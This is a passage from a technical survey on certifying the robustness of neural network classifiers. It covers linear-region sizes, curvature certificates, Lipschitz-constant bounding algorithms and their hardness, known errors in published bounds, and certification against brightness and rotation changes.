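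The paper measured edge distances on the 10,000 MNIST test images for a four-layer ReLU network, before and after adding a training penalty that enlarges the regions:

| Training | Accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| Penalty, same accuracy | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| Stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.435 |

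If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one 8-bit step is a perturbation of length 0.0039. This is more than six times the ordinary network's median edge distance, so for most of its test images the exact linear ball contains no other 8-bit image. The penalty raised the median about 15-fold at equal accuracy, but shifting every pixel by one step is a perturbation of length 0.11, which exceeds the largest distance in the second row. Bigger networks probably have smaller edge distances, because the formula takes a minimum over every hidden unit.

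Region counts provide less direct evidence. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) counts the regions on a plane through three training images of different classes. After training on MNIST, a supervised classifier had 12,817 regions and the self-supervised encoder SimCLR had 4,297. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the counts were 78,178 and 8,080. SimCLR was also 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The fairest comparison is with a supervised contrastive encoder, which needed about 7,200 regions to match SimCLR's accuracy on MNIST, so the difference is real but much smaller.

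A plane also makes regions look larger than they are, because the nearest edge usually lies off the plane. In 784 dimensions, only about a twentieth of a gradient's length typically lies in a randomly oriented plane, so edges appear about 20 times as far away as they are. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that a finely divided input space could make a network less stable, but they measured accuracy and did not test this.

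A decision can be robust even when the linear regions are small, because the slope may hardly change from one region to the next. If the factor 4 in the example were 0.01, the linear region would still end at 0.5, but the decision would not change until 1.97. A slope bound of 0.51 over a ball of radius 2 certifies the decision up to 1.96. For networks with many small regions, a useful certificate has to bound the slope across all the regions in the ball.

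### Curvature bounds for smooth networks

A network with smooth activations has no linear regions of this kind, but its gradient may change slowly. Let b be the length of the margin's gradient at x, and let K be a sound bound on its curvature, so that the gradient at distance t differs from the one at x by at most Kt. The slope at distance t is then at most b + Kt. Putting this into the integral for the growing ball gives

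g(x + d) ≥ g(x) − br − Kr²/2, where r = ‖d‖

The last term bounds the remainder of the first-order expansion. The right-hand side reaches zero at

r = [−b + √(b² + 2K g(x))] / K

Weng and colleagues' second-order CLEVER score has the same form but uses a sampled estimate of K. The formula gives a certified radius when K is a proven bound.

We can apply this to the example by replacing max(0, u) with the smooth softplus function ln(1 + e^(βu))/β, where β sets how sharp the corner is. The curvature bound K then equals β. The table also includes a further refinement from *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026). It uses the Hessian at x and a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, so the remainder grows only with the cube of the distance.

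| Information used | Radius for β = 10 | Radius for β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope bound of 4.5 for all inputs | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Gradient at x and curvature bound | 0.397 | 0.137 |
| Gradient and Hessian at x, cubic remainder | 0.481 | 0.114 |
| True distance | 0.649 | 0.667 |

The two margins are nearly the same function, but the ranking of the methods reverses. The sharper corner has ten times the curvature in a tenth of the space, and a bound for all inputs is computed as if this curvature continued throughout the ball. The curvature radius is larger than the slope radius when K is below 2L(L − b)/g(x), which is about 36 in the example. This condition is equivalent to one that Entesari and colleagues prove. A program that has the constants for the most elaborate bound can compute the other two with almost no extra computation, and Entesari and Fazlyab keep whichever of the three is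 best.

Curvature bounds suit the 2-norm better than the maximum norm. If each of n inputs may change by ε, the first-order term is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and the remainder can be as large as Knε²/2. For the wing camera, n = 216,000 and ε = 1/255, so nε² is about 3.3.

A curvature bound also does not guarantee robustness if the formula omits the gradient. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) found this mistake in a published certificate based on the flatness of the loss. Training can bring the average gradient of the loss close to zero while the gradients for individual examples remain nonzero. For a permitted loss increase of 0.0001, the published formula gave a safe radius of 0.0299, but in the counterexample a perturbation of length 0.01 raised the loss by 0.00232, 23 times the permitted amount. The corrected certificate covers perturbations of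 the network's features, so applying it to images requires a Lipschitz bound on the layers that produce those features.

### Second-order certificates on trained networks

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks and used them more precisely than the formula for r does. They look for the closest point to x where the margin is zero, which is hard to find because the margin can have many hills and valleys. Half the squared distance from x is a bowl with curvature 1 in every direction. Adding a small enough multiple of the margin keeps the sum bowl-shaped, and the bounds on the Hessian's eigenvalues determine how large that multiple can be. They can then reliably find the sum's lowest point, and the largest minimum value over all permitted multiples gives a lower bound on the distance.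 If the lowest point lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example.

The networks tested on MNIST are sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer. The certified share in the table is for a 2-norm radius of 0.5. CROWN, in the last column, is an algorithm that carries linear bounds through the layers.

| Layers | Training | Accuracy | Certified share | Mean curvature radius | Mean CROWN radius |
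|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.37% | 0% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.39% | 0% | 0.0045 | 0.195 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 | 0.406 |

CROWN proves a radius 43 times as large on average for the standard four-layer network, so most of the shortfall comes from the curvature bound. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the standard networks are fragile. The curvature bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, and it grows quickly with depth unless training keeps it small. Training with the penalty makes the bound better than CROWN at every depth and lowers accuracy by one percentage point or less.

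Singla and Feizi computed these percentages on only 150 correctly classified images and, unless they state otherwise, certified only against the second-highest-scoring class. The decision boundary with a lower-scoring class could be closer if that class has a steeper gradient, so a full certificate would have to check all nine other classes.

Entesari and colleagues extended the method to convolutional and residual networks, using a curvature bound computed layer by layer and the closed-form radius given above. Their version requires the gradient to change at a limited rate, but does not require a second derivative at every point. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network trained with a curvature penalty had 62.1% accuracy and 52.09% certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 36/255. A convolutional network trained with the penalty had 61.15% and 49.53%. Without the penalty, the convolutional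 network's accuracy was about 19 points higher, at 79.95%, but the method certified none of its decisions. The certified radius is also small, since shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one 8-bit step gives a perturbation of length 55/255, which lies outside it.

The same curvature bound can prove that a decision is unsafe. A step of length r down the gradient lowers the margin by at least br − Kr²/2. If this exceeds g(x) for some r, the bound proves, without an attack, that an adversarial example exists at that distance. For one fully connected CIFAR-10 network, this method proved 645 of 10,000 test images vulnerable within 36/255. Entesari and colleagues conclude that the network's accuracy under the worst perturbation lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. Their PGD attack had already reduced the accuracy to 48.46%, which is a tighter upper limit than the proof gives.

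### Departures from linearity at ordinary perturbation sizes

The usual measure of local linearity is the largest gap between a function and its first-order expansion in the region. In the ReLU example, the gap is 0 up to a radius of 0.5 and reaches 6 at a radius of 2, where the linear estimate had put the boundary. If γ is a proven upper bound on the gap for the margin, the decision is safe within r whenever g(x) exceeds br + γ. In practice, researchers search for the largest gap with an attack, which gives only a lower bound on it and so cannot certify the decision.

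Sampling random points can miss much of the nonlinearity. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* measured how much the gradient of the true class's score changes within a small box around each image, for a ResNet trained on Caltech-256 photographs. The change was summed over all pixels, and its median across images was 777 when averaged over random points and 1,118 at the worst point found.

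Single-step adversarial training depends heavily on local linearity. Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version, and the attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step to a corner of the permitted box. If the loss were linear over the box, that corner would be the worst point. But training can produce a network whose loss is so nonlinear that the attack misses the worst point. Suppose the margin at distance x along the attack direction is 4|x − 0.5| − 1 and the permitted step is 1. The margin is 1 at both the image and the end of the step, so the attack fails and the training loss is low. Halfway along, the margin is −1, so the network misclassifies that point. Training of this kind can go well for many epochs and then collapse, a failure known as *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy against the single-step attack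 stays high, but PGD, which takes smaller steps, causes the network to misclassify almost every image.

One response is to penalise nonlinearity during training. According to Singla and Feizi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both showed in 2019 that penalising an estimate of the curvature at the training images gives about as much resistance to attacks as adversarial training. Because these penalties use estimates, a network trained with them still needs a separate proof of robustness.

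Some curvature in the activation function can help a network resist attacks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared activation functions in adversarially trained networks and found robustness highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For softplus, this corresponds to a β between 16 and 40. The paper attributes the decline above 10 to a sharper loss as a function of the weights, which is a different curvature from the K in a certificate. The sigmoid that Singla and Feizi used has a largest second derivative of about 0.1. The comparison is rough because larger weights can make up for a smoother activation, but it suggests that the most robust activations against attacks may be too sharp for a good curvature certificate.

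## Algorithms that bound the Jacobian over a region

A certified radius requires a proven upper bound on the slope over the region. This bound is hard to compute when some ReLUs are on at some points of the region and off at others. If no ReLU switches, the network is affine on the region and a single Jacobian gives the exact Lipschitz constant. Each ReLU that switches has a slope of 0 or 1, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The faster algorithms include combinations that the network cannot produce, which can raise the bound but never lower it, and the exact algorithms search through the possible combinations.

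### Products of layer norms

The bound that takes the least computation uses only the network's weights. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so a program multiplies the norms of the weight matrices and the constants of the activation functions. The constant is 1 for ReLU. Luo and colleagues show that it is exactly 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, although earlier papers gave 1 for both. This correction makes the bound 4,096 times smaller for a network with six sigmoid layers.

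The product of the layers' norms works for any norm and for very large networks, but it does not depend on the region. It also assumes that every layer receives its input along the direction it stretches most. For example, the function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a network with two layers, each with spectral norm √2. The product is therefore 2, although the slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and such overestimates multiply with depth.

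The product of the layer norms is a sound bound only if each norm is computed soundly. If power iteration stops too early, the bound may be too small. A safe replacement for a layer's spectral norm is the square root of the product of its largest row sum and largest column sum, both computed from the absolute values of the weights.

### Bounds on each entry

A local method first runs a forward pass that computes an interval for the input of every ReLU over the region. If the interval excludes zero, the slope of that ReLU is fixed at 0 or 1. Otherwise the slope may be anything from 0 to 1. In a network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian entry for output j and input k is

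J_jk = Σ_r V_jr a_r W_rk

where W and V hold the weights of the first and second layers and a_r is the slope of unit r. The entry is largest when the undecided slopes are 1 for positive terms and 0 for negative ones, and smallest when they are the other way round. Fast-Lip works this way. *RecurJac* (2018) extends the idea to deeper networks by working backwards from the output, with intervals for the later layers' Jacobian in place of V. Replacing each entry by its largest possible absolute value gives a matrix whose norm bounds the norm of J, and this holds for any p-norm.

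For |x|, the two slopes enter with opposite signs, so the derivative lies between −1 and 1 and the bound of 1 is exact. Entry bounds do worse on

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1)

which is zero between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere. Here the derivative is the sum of the two slopes. Over the region from −2 to 2 both units are undecided, so the bound is 2, although no input switches on both.

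DeepJ, an analysis by Laurel and colleagues, computes similar intervals in the forward direction. Its *dual intervals* pair a range for each value with a range for its derivative. According to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), DeepJ focuses on perturbations described by a single number. For these perturbations, each value needs only one derivative range, however many pixels change.

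### Linear bounds through the backward pass

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a quantity as independent, so its bounds can be too wide when a quantity appears twice. Suppose J, the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit, lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the derivative with respect to an input is aJ − J, where a is an undecided slope between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts both aJ and J between −1.5 and 1.5, and their difference between −3 and 3. The true range is −1.5 to 1.5, because the expression equals (a − 1)J.

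Shi and colleagues replace the interval for aJ with two lines:

0.5J − 0.75 ≤ aJ ≤ 0.5J + 0.75

Subtracting J leaves bounds of −0.5J − 0.75 and −0.5J + 0.75, which stay between −1.5 and 1.5. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Their program carries such lines through the whole backward pass and also bounds the absolute values in the norm by lines. This gives a sound bound for the maximum norm, under which the norm of J is its largest row sum of absolute entries. They also show that *RecurJac* is a special case of their method that uses intervals instead of sloping lines in the undecided cases.

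If time allows, the program tightens the result by *branch and bound*. It picks an undecided ReLU, computes one bound with the slope set to 0 and another with the slope set to 1, and keeps the larger bound. It then splits whichever case has the highest bound. The table gives averages over 100 test images. The program used branch and bound only on the MNIST networks.

| Network | Layer norms | *RecurJac* | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
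|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 | 52 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 | 60 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

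Branching cut the bound for the fully connected network from 688 to 397, but lowered the bound for the MNIST convolutional network only from 5,473 to 5,459. A minute probably allows too few splits for the number of undecided ReLUs in the larger network.

These bounds are much lower than those from the layer norms, but still too high to certify much. If each score changes by at most L per unit of input change in the maximum norm, the margin changes by at most 2L per unit. With a margin of 10 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound of 25,096 gives a certified radius of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one 8-bit step. The bound of 397 gives 0.0126, or about three steps. Bounding the margin directly, instead of all the scores, would usually give a larger radius.

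### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the constant in the 2-norm. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The input of hidden unit i changes by Δzᵢ, its output by Δhᵢ, and the network's output by Δf. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δhᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ, and the product Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest L for which

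L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

holds for all values of Δx and Δh. For the real network, the right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best L under such a condition is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

The program uses only the weights and the slope limits of the activation functions, not the biases or the region. It therefore bounds the global Lipschitz constant, and this bound also holds locally. The "neuron" variant has one multiplier per hidden unit, while the "layer" variant has one per layer, so it runs faster but gives a looser bound.

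The three relaxations can be compared on small functions, the last of which is h(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). All values are for the 2-norm over regions where every ReLU is undecided.

| Method | \|x\| | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entry bounds | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| LipSDP, neuron variant | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Entry bounds are worst on h because its two entries, a + b and a − b, cannot reach their extremes of 2 and 1 together. LipSDP captures this dependence. It does not capture the one in f because its constraints allow both units to be on at once.

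The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden unit. The block for the wing camera's 216,000 inputs alone would take 373 gigabytes in double precision. Depth is also a problem, so the LipSDP paper split a network with 100 hidden layers into pieces of six layers and computed a constant for each. Multiplying these constants gives a sound bound but brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

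*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to the neighbourhood of a target input. It uses a richer set of multipliers and adds a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The programs become intractable at a few hundred ReLUs, so the method first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the target.

### Layer by layer, with local slopes

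*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* breaks the large semidefinite program into one small problem per layer and uses the region to narrow the slope limits. A matrix M, initially the identity, carries the information forward. At each layer the program

1. uses M to bound how fast each unit's input can change with the network's input;
2. multiplies that rate by the region's radius and adds and subtracts the result from the unit's value at the centre, which gives an interval;
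3. finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function on that interval;
4. chooses the multipliers for the layer and updates M.

The last layer's weights and the final M give the bound. Computation time grows linearly with depth, but the method chooses each layer's multipliers by considering only the next layer, so they may not be the best for the whole network. The "Acc" variant optimises one multiplier per neuron, "Fast" optimises one per layer, and "CF" replaces the optimisation with a formula.

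The tests used random networks with five inputs and two outputs, over a ball of radius 1. The smaller networks used ReLU and had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, with a time limit of 10 minutes. The larger networks used the smooth activation ELU and had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, with a time limit of one hour. Using one processor core, all three variants finished on 70 layers of 100 neurons and on 60 layers of 120. CF took negligible time. LipSDP had to split the larger networks into ten-layer pieces and used three cores. On one network with 40 layers, its bound was more than 10⁷ times that of Acc. Part of this gap arises because LipSDP bounds the slope for all inputs, while Acc bounds it only within the ball.

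The paper also shrank the ball around one input of a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and Leaky ReLU activations, whose slope is 0.01 for negative values. The layer product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian norm at the centre was 0.0015. As the radius fell from 5 to 1/3125, all three bounds decreased by many orders of magnitude. Acc dropped sharply at 1/25 and Fast at 1/125, and both then approached the Jacobian norm at the centre. Once every unit's interval excludes zero, the lower and upper slope limits are equal, so each layer is affine over the ball and the bound equals the norm of one Jacobian. For images, this may happen only at very small radii. In the ordinary MNIST network described earlier, the median distance from an input to the edge of its linear region was 0.0006.

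The local bounds from Fast gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times as large as the layer product did on an MNIST network that had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained with a Jacobian penalty.

### Why exact computation is NP-hard

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact 2-norm Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. A reduction from one of these problems, *max-cut*, shows why. Max-cut is the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

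Any connected graph can be turned into a network with one input per edge and one ReLU per vertex. Each edge has a direction, and its input enters the ReLU at the edge's start with weight 1 and the ReLU at its end with weight −1. The output is the sum of all the ReLUs. When one group of ReLUs is on and the rest are off, an edge within either group contributes 0 to the gradient, because its two weights cancel if both ReLUs are on and have no effect if both are off. An edge between the groups contributes 1 or −1, so the gradient's length is the square root of the number of edges between the groups. For every division of the ReLUs into two non-empty groups, some input turns one group on and the other off. The square of the Lipschitz constant is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut.

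The difficulty remains even in a smaller region. This network has no biases, so scaling an input towards zero leaves every ReLU in the same state. Any ball around the zero input therefore contains all the divisions.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* shows that the constant is also hard to approximate. For the 1-norm and the maximum norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture. These results concern the hardest networks of each size, and the constant may be much easier to compute or approximate for a trained network.

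### Exact search

The LipMIP algorithm from the same paper gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. It writes the forward pass, the backward pass and the norm as linear constraints, and an integer-programming solver finds the largest norm. The standard version handles one output with the 1-norm or the maximum norm. Allowing the variables to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, LipLP, which gives an upper bound on the largest norm.

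The paper compared the upper bounds on two sets of small networks. The networks in the first set distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. They had 784 inputs, and the region had size 0.1 in the maximum norm. The networks in the second set had 10 inputs, and the region was the whole unit cube. The percentages show how far each bound exceeded the exact constant.

| Method | 784 inputs, small region | Time | 10 inputs, unit cube | Time |
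|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.23 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| Layer norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

The local methods are better on the small region, where most ReLUs are known to stay active or inactive, and LipSDP is better on the large one. The 784 inputs also put LipSDP at a disadvantage, because its 2-norm bound must be multiplied by up to 28, the square root of the number of inputs, to hold for the maximum norm. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) calls semidefinite bounds the best achievable in polynomial time. The first column shows that this claim does not extend to local bounds in other norms.

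An exact search that runs out of time can return a loose bound. On a synthetic problem with 64 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues stopped LipMIP after 1,000 seconds, when its bound was 102.64. The layer product gave a bound of 33.02, and their own method reached 16.30 in 14 seconds. All three bounds are sound, so a user can run several methods and keep the smallest bound.

LipBaB, published in 2021, searches by dividing the region itself and works with any p-norm. It takes the part of the region with the highest upper bound, splits it where an undecided unit switches, and checks whether the split also decides other units. For the function f above, requiring x to exceed 1 switches the second unit off, so one split reduces the bound from 2 to the exact value, 1. LipBaB discards any part whose upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere, and it can stop at any time with both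 a lower and an upper bound. ExLipBaB, by Splittgerber, extends the algorithm from ReLU networks to all continuous piecewise linear networks.

Splittgerber tested it on a network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements through two hidden layers of 24 units. The network uses the *MaxMin* activation, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. The exact global constant in the 2-norm is 4.23, compared with 6.10 from the layer norms and 4.70 from the MaxMin version of LipSDP.

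| Region, for every input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Within ±0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| Within ±0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| Within ±0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| Within ±1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

LipSDP took 0.012 seconds on this network. The exact search took about 30,000 times as long and removed an excess of 11% from the bound. The gain was larger on a MaxMin network for predicting the age of abalone, where LipSDP gave 8.83 and the exact constant is 4.49.

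The search did not finish in 12 hours for a ReLU network of the same shape on the wine data. But ReLU was faster for the abalone network, where the search took 21 seconds, compared with 358 seconds for MaxMin. Splittgerber found that the complexity of the data affected the search time even more than the size of the network did.

### An upper bound that was too low

In one of Splittgerber's tests, a supposed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was below the exact value. The test used a ReLU network that predicted bicycle rentals and had hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 units. ExLipBaB took almost 11 hours to find the exact constant, 10,802, while the most elaborate variant of LipSDP, "network", returned a bound of 5,895 in five seconds. A certified radius computed from that bound could be 1.8 times too large.

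Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, had already published the explanation. The network variant adds multipliers for pairs of neurons. They rest on a lemma that the *difference* between two neurons' changes also obeys the slope limits:

(Δh₁ − Δh₂)(Δz₁ − Δz₂ − Δh₁ + Δh₂) ≥ 0

This is false. If the first ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, the first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The first input's change minus the second's is then 0.5, and the same difference for the outputs is −1, so the left-hand side is −1.5.

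Pauli and colleagues' second counterexample is a whole network with one input and two tanh units. It approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant near 1. Both units have the same input weight, so Δz₁ always equals Δz₂. The false inequality then implies that Δh₁ equals Δh₂, so the network's output, which is the difference between the two units, appears never to change. The network variant therefore accepts any L above zero as a bound, however small. Pauli and colleagues repair the theorem by removing the pair multipliers, which leaves the neuron and layer variants intact.

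Splittgerber's 2026 paper still used the network variant of LipSDP by default for ReLU networks, so its other ReLU figures for LipSDP are also unreliable. On a wine network with two hidden layers of 12 units, the network variant gave a bound of 1.30 and the neuron variant gave 1.84, while the exact Lipschitz constant is 1.74. Evaluating Jacobians at five million grid points took 2.65 seconds and found a slope of 1.677, which was enough to refute the bound of 1.30 without an exact search.

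*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* correctly defines the upper slope limit as the largest slope on a unit's interval, but its explicit formula for tanh uses the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero. On the interval from −1 to 1, the formula gives 0.42, although the largest slope is 1, at zero. The error does not affect the reported tests, which used other activations, but a program that followed the formula could return an unsound bound for a tanh network.

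Rounding is another source of error. A semidefinite solver works to a tolerance and may accept a matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue, in which case the inequality behind L does not quite hold. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore checks each layer's matrix after solving and switches to a simpler variant if the check fails. The check also runs in floating point, so a strict proof would need to account for its rounding errors, for example with interval arithmetic that rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. A strict proof would also need to account for rounding in the forward intervals, because if it moves the end of a unit's interval across zero, the program may treat an undecided ReLU as fixed.

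Comparing results with known answers can reveal mistakes. Shi and colleagues confirmed that their bound stayed above LipMIP's exact value on the smallest network, and ExLipBaB reproduced LipBaB's constants for four networks to more than ten decimal places. These checks make an error less likely but cannot rule one out on other networks.

### Bounding the outputs directly

Most verification programs bound each ReLU's output by straight lines over its input interval and propagate these bounds through the network to the margin, without computing a Jacobian. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the decision is certified for that region. For the earlier one-input example, g(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 4 max(0, x − 0.5), this method certifies every radius up to the true distance of 0.667, because the line above the ReLU meets it at both ends of the interval. The Lipschitz argument with a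 single ball certifies a radius of at most 0.5.

When both are computed exactly, the direct method is at least as good as a Lipschitz certificate, because the true minimum of the margin is at least as high as the certificate's lower bound. The direct method also has less to compute. LipMIP adds the backward pass to the integer programs that exact verifiers use for the forward pass, and Shi and colleagues' method must bound the forward pass before it can bound the Jacobian.

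With relaxed bounds, the Jacobian method can certify a larger radius than the direct linear bound. Consider the margin 1 − h(x₁, x₂), with h as before and the image at zero. In the maximum norm, the decision changes at a distance of 0.5, but both methods certify only 1/3 before any ReLU is split. If each program then splits the first ReLU, the Jacobian bound certifies the full 0.5. With that ReLU's slope fixed at 1, the gradient of h is (1 + b, 1 − b), and its absolute entries add up to 2 whatever b is. With the slope fixed at 0, they add up to at most 2. The direct bound stays at 1/3 until the program also splits the second ReLU, because the line bounding that ReLU from above is too high in the corner where x₁ and x₂ are both largest. The Jacobian method has the advantage when the network's slope varies less than the straight-line bounds on its outputs allow for.

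The curvature certificates described earlier fit this pattern. On the four-layer network, they beat CROWN, which bounds outputs directly, only when the network was trained with a curvature penalty.

A Jacobian bound also limits how much the output can differ between any two inputs in the region, so one computation can be used for many images and any tolerance on a measurement. The signs of the Jacobian's entries can prove that an output always rises with an input. For a network that predicts income, Shi and colleagues proved for 98 of 100 people that the high-income score rises with weekly working hours.

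### The largest networks so far

In work published by 2026, linear bound propagation has been tested on larger inputs than the other methods in this section, and layer-by-layer semidefinite programs have been tested on deeper networks. The largest inputs are TinyImageNet photographs, with 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values. For these, Shi and colleagues took 137 seconds per image to bound the Jacobian of a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* handled about 7,000 hidden neurons in up to 70 layers, but with only five inputs. Exact constants are available only for much smaller networks, and computing one for the bicycle network, which has 44 hidden units, took almost 11 hours.

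The wing camera has about 18 times as many inputs as a TinyImageNet photograph. The 2026 verification competition includes VGG-16, so direct verifiers are already being tried on inputs of roughly the camera's size. Splittgerber expects exact search to remain limited to the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their sparse structure.

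## Weather, rotation and other large disturbances

Adding 0.1 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the picture slightly paler. The image has 150,528 values, so the change has a 2-norm of 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8. This is 275 times 36/255, the radius at which Entesari and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks. Image size explains part of the difference, but even on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same change is 39 times that radius. In the maximum norm, the change is 25.5 steps of an 8-bit image, while benchmark regions commonly allow changes of one to eight steps.

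### Why a bigger ball does not help

A certificate for a ball of radius 38.8 would cover the brightening, but no useful network could have one. The ball also contains every image in which 501 pixels change from black to white, enough to fill a patch 22 pixels square. A patch that size can hold a whole pedestrian in a road scene, so a network whose decision held throughout the ball would have to make the same decision with or without the pedestrian.

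The maximum norm has the same problem. If every pixel value may change by 0.1, an object can vanish whenever its brightness differs from the background's by 0.2 or less. A grey car in fog might differ by that little.

Enlarging the ball also tends to raise the bound on the slope, as it raised Splittgerber's exact constants, so the certified radius shrinks once the ball passes a certain size.

### A few parameters in place of many pixels

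The main alternative to pixel norms is to describe the disturbance by a few numbers, such as an angle, a scale, a brightness shift or a fog density. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach because methods built for pixel norms cannot certify rotation or scaling.

Let κ be the parameter and g(κ) the image it produces, with g(0) the original. As κ varies, g(κ) traces a curve through the space of images, and only the images on that curve need a proof. If m is the margin, the chain rule gives its slope along the curve:

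dm/dκ = ∇m(g(κ)) · g′(κ)

Here g′(κ) lists the rates at which the pixel values change. For a brightness shift b, every value changes at rate 1, so

dm/db = ∂m/∂x₁ + ∂m/∂x₂ + … + ∂m/∂xₙ

The slope is the sum of the gradient's entries, so positive and negative entries cancel. A bound based on the gradient's Euclidean length ignores this cancellation. It limits the slope to √150,528 ≈ 388 times that length, which the slope reaches only if all the entries are equal.

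Suppose the margin is 2 and, at every brightness in the range, the gradient has length 1 and entries that sum to 5. The length alone proves the decision safe up to a brightening of 2/388 = 0.005, a little more than one 8-bit step, while the sum proves it safe up to 2/5 = 0.4. If a network starts by subtracting the image's mean, the sum is exactly zero, so uniform brightening cannot change the decision as long as no pixel reaches the limit of the scale, however large the network's spectral norm is.

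Having one parameter also makes it practical to split the range into pieces. If the slope is at most L over a piece of width w, the decision holds throughout the piece as long as the margin at its midpoint exceeds Lw/2. If L is 2,000 per radian and the margin is above 1 at every midpoint, pieces 0.001 radians wide are narrow enough, and about 350 of them cover all rotations of up to 10° either way. Halving every side of a pixel box for the same image would produce 2^150,528 pieces.

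Saturation adds kinks, because a pixel that reaches 1 stops getting brighter and its rate drops from 1 to 0. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, work through such a case for a change of contrast:

x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α)))

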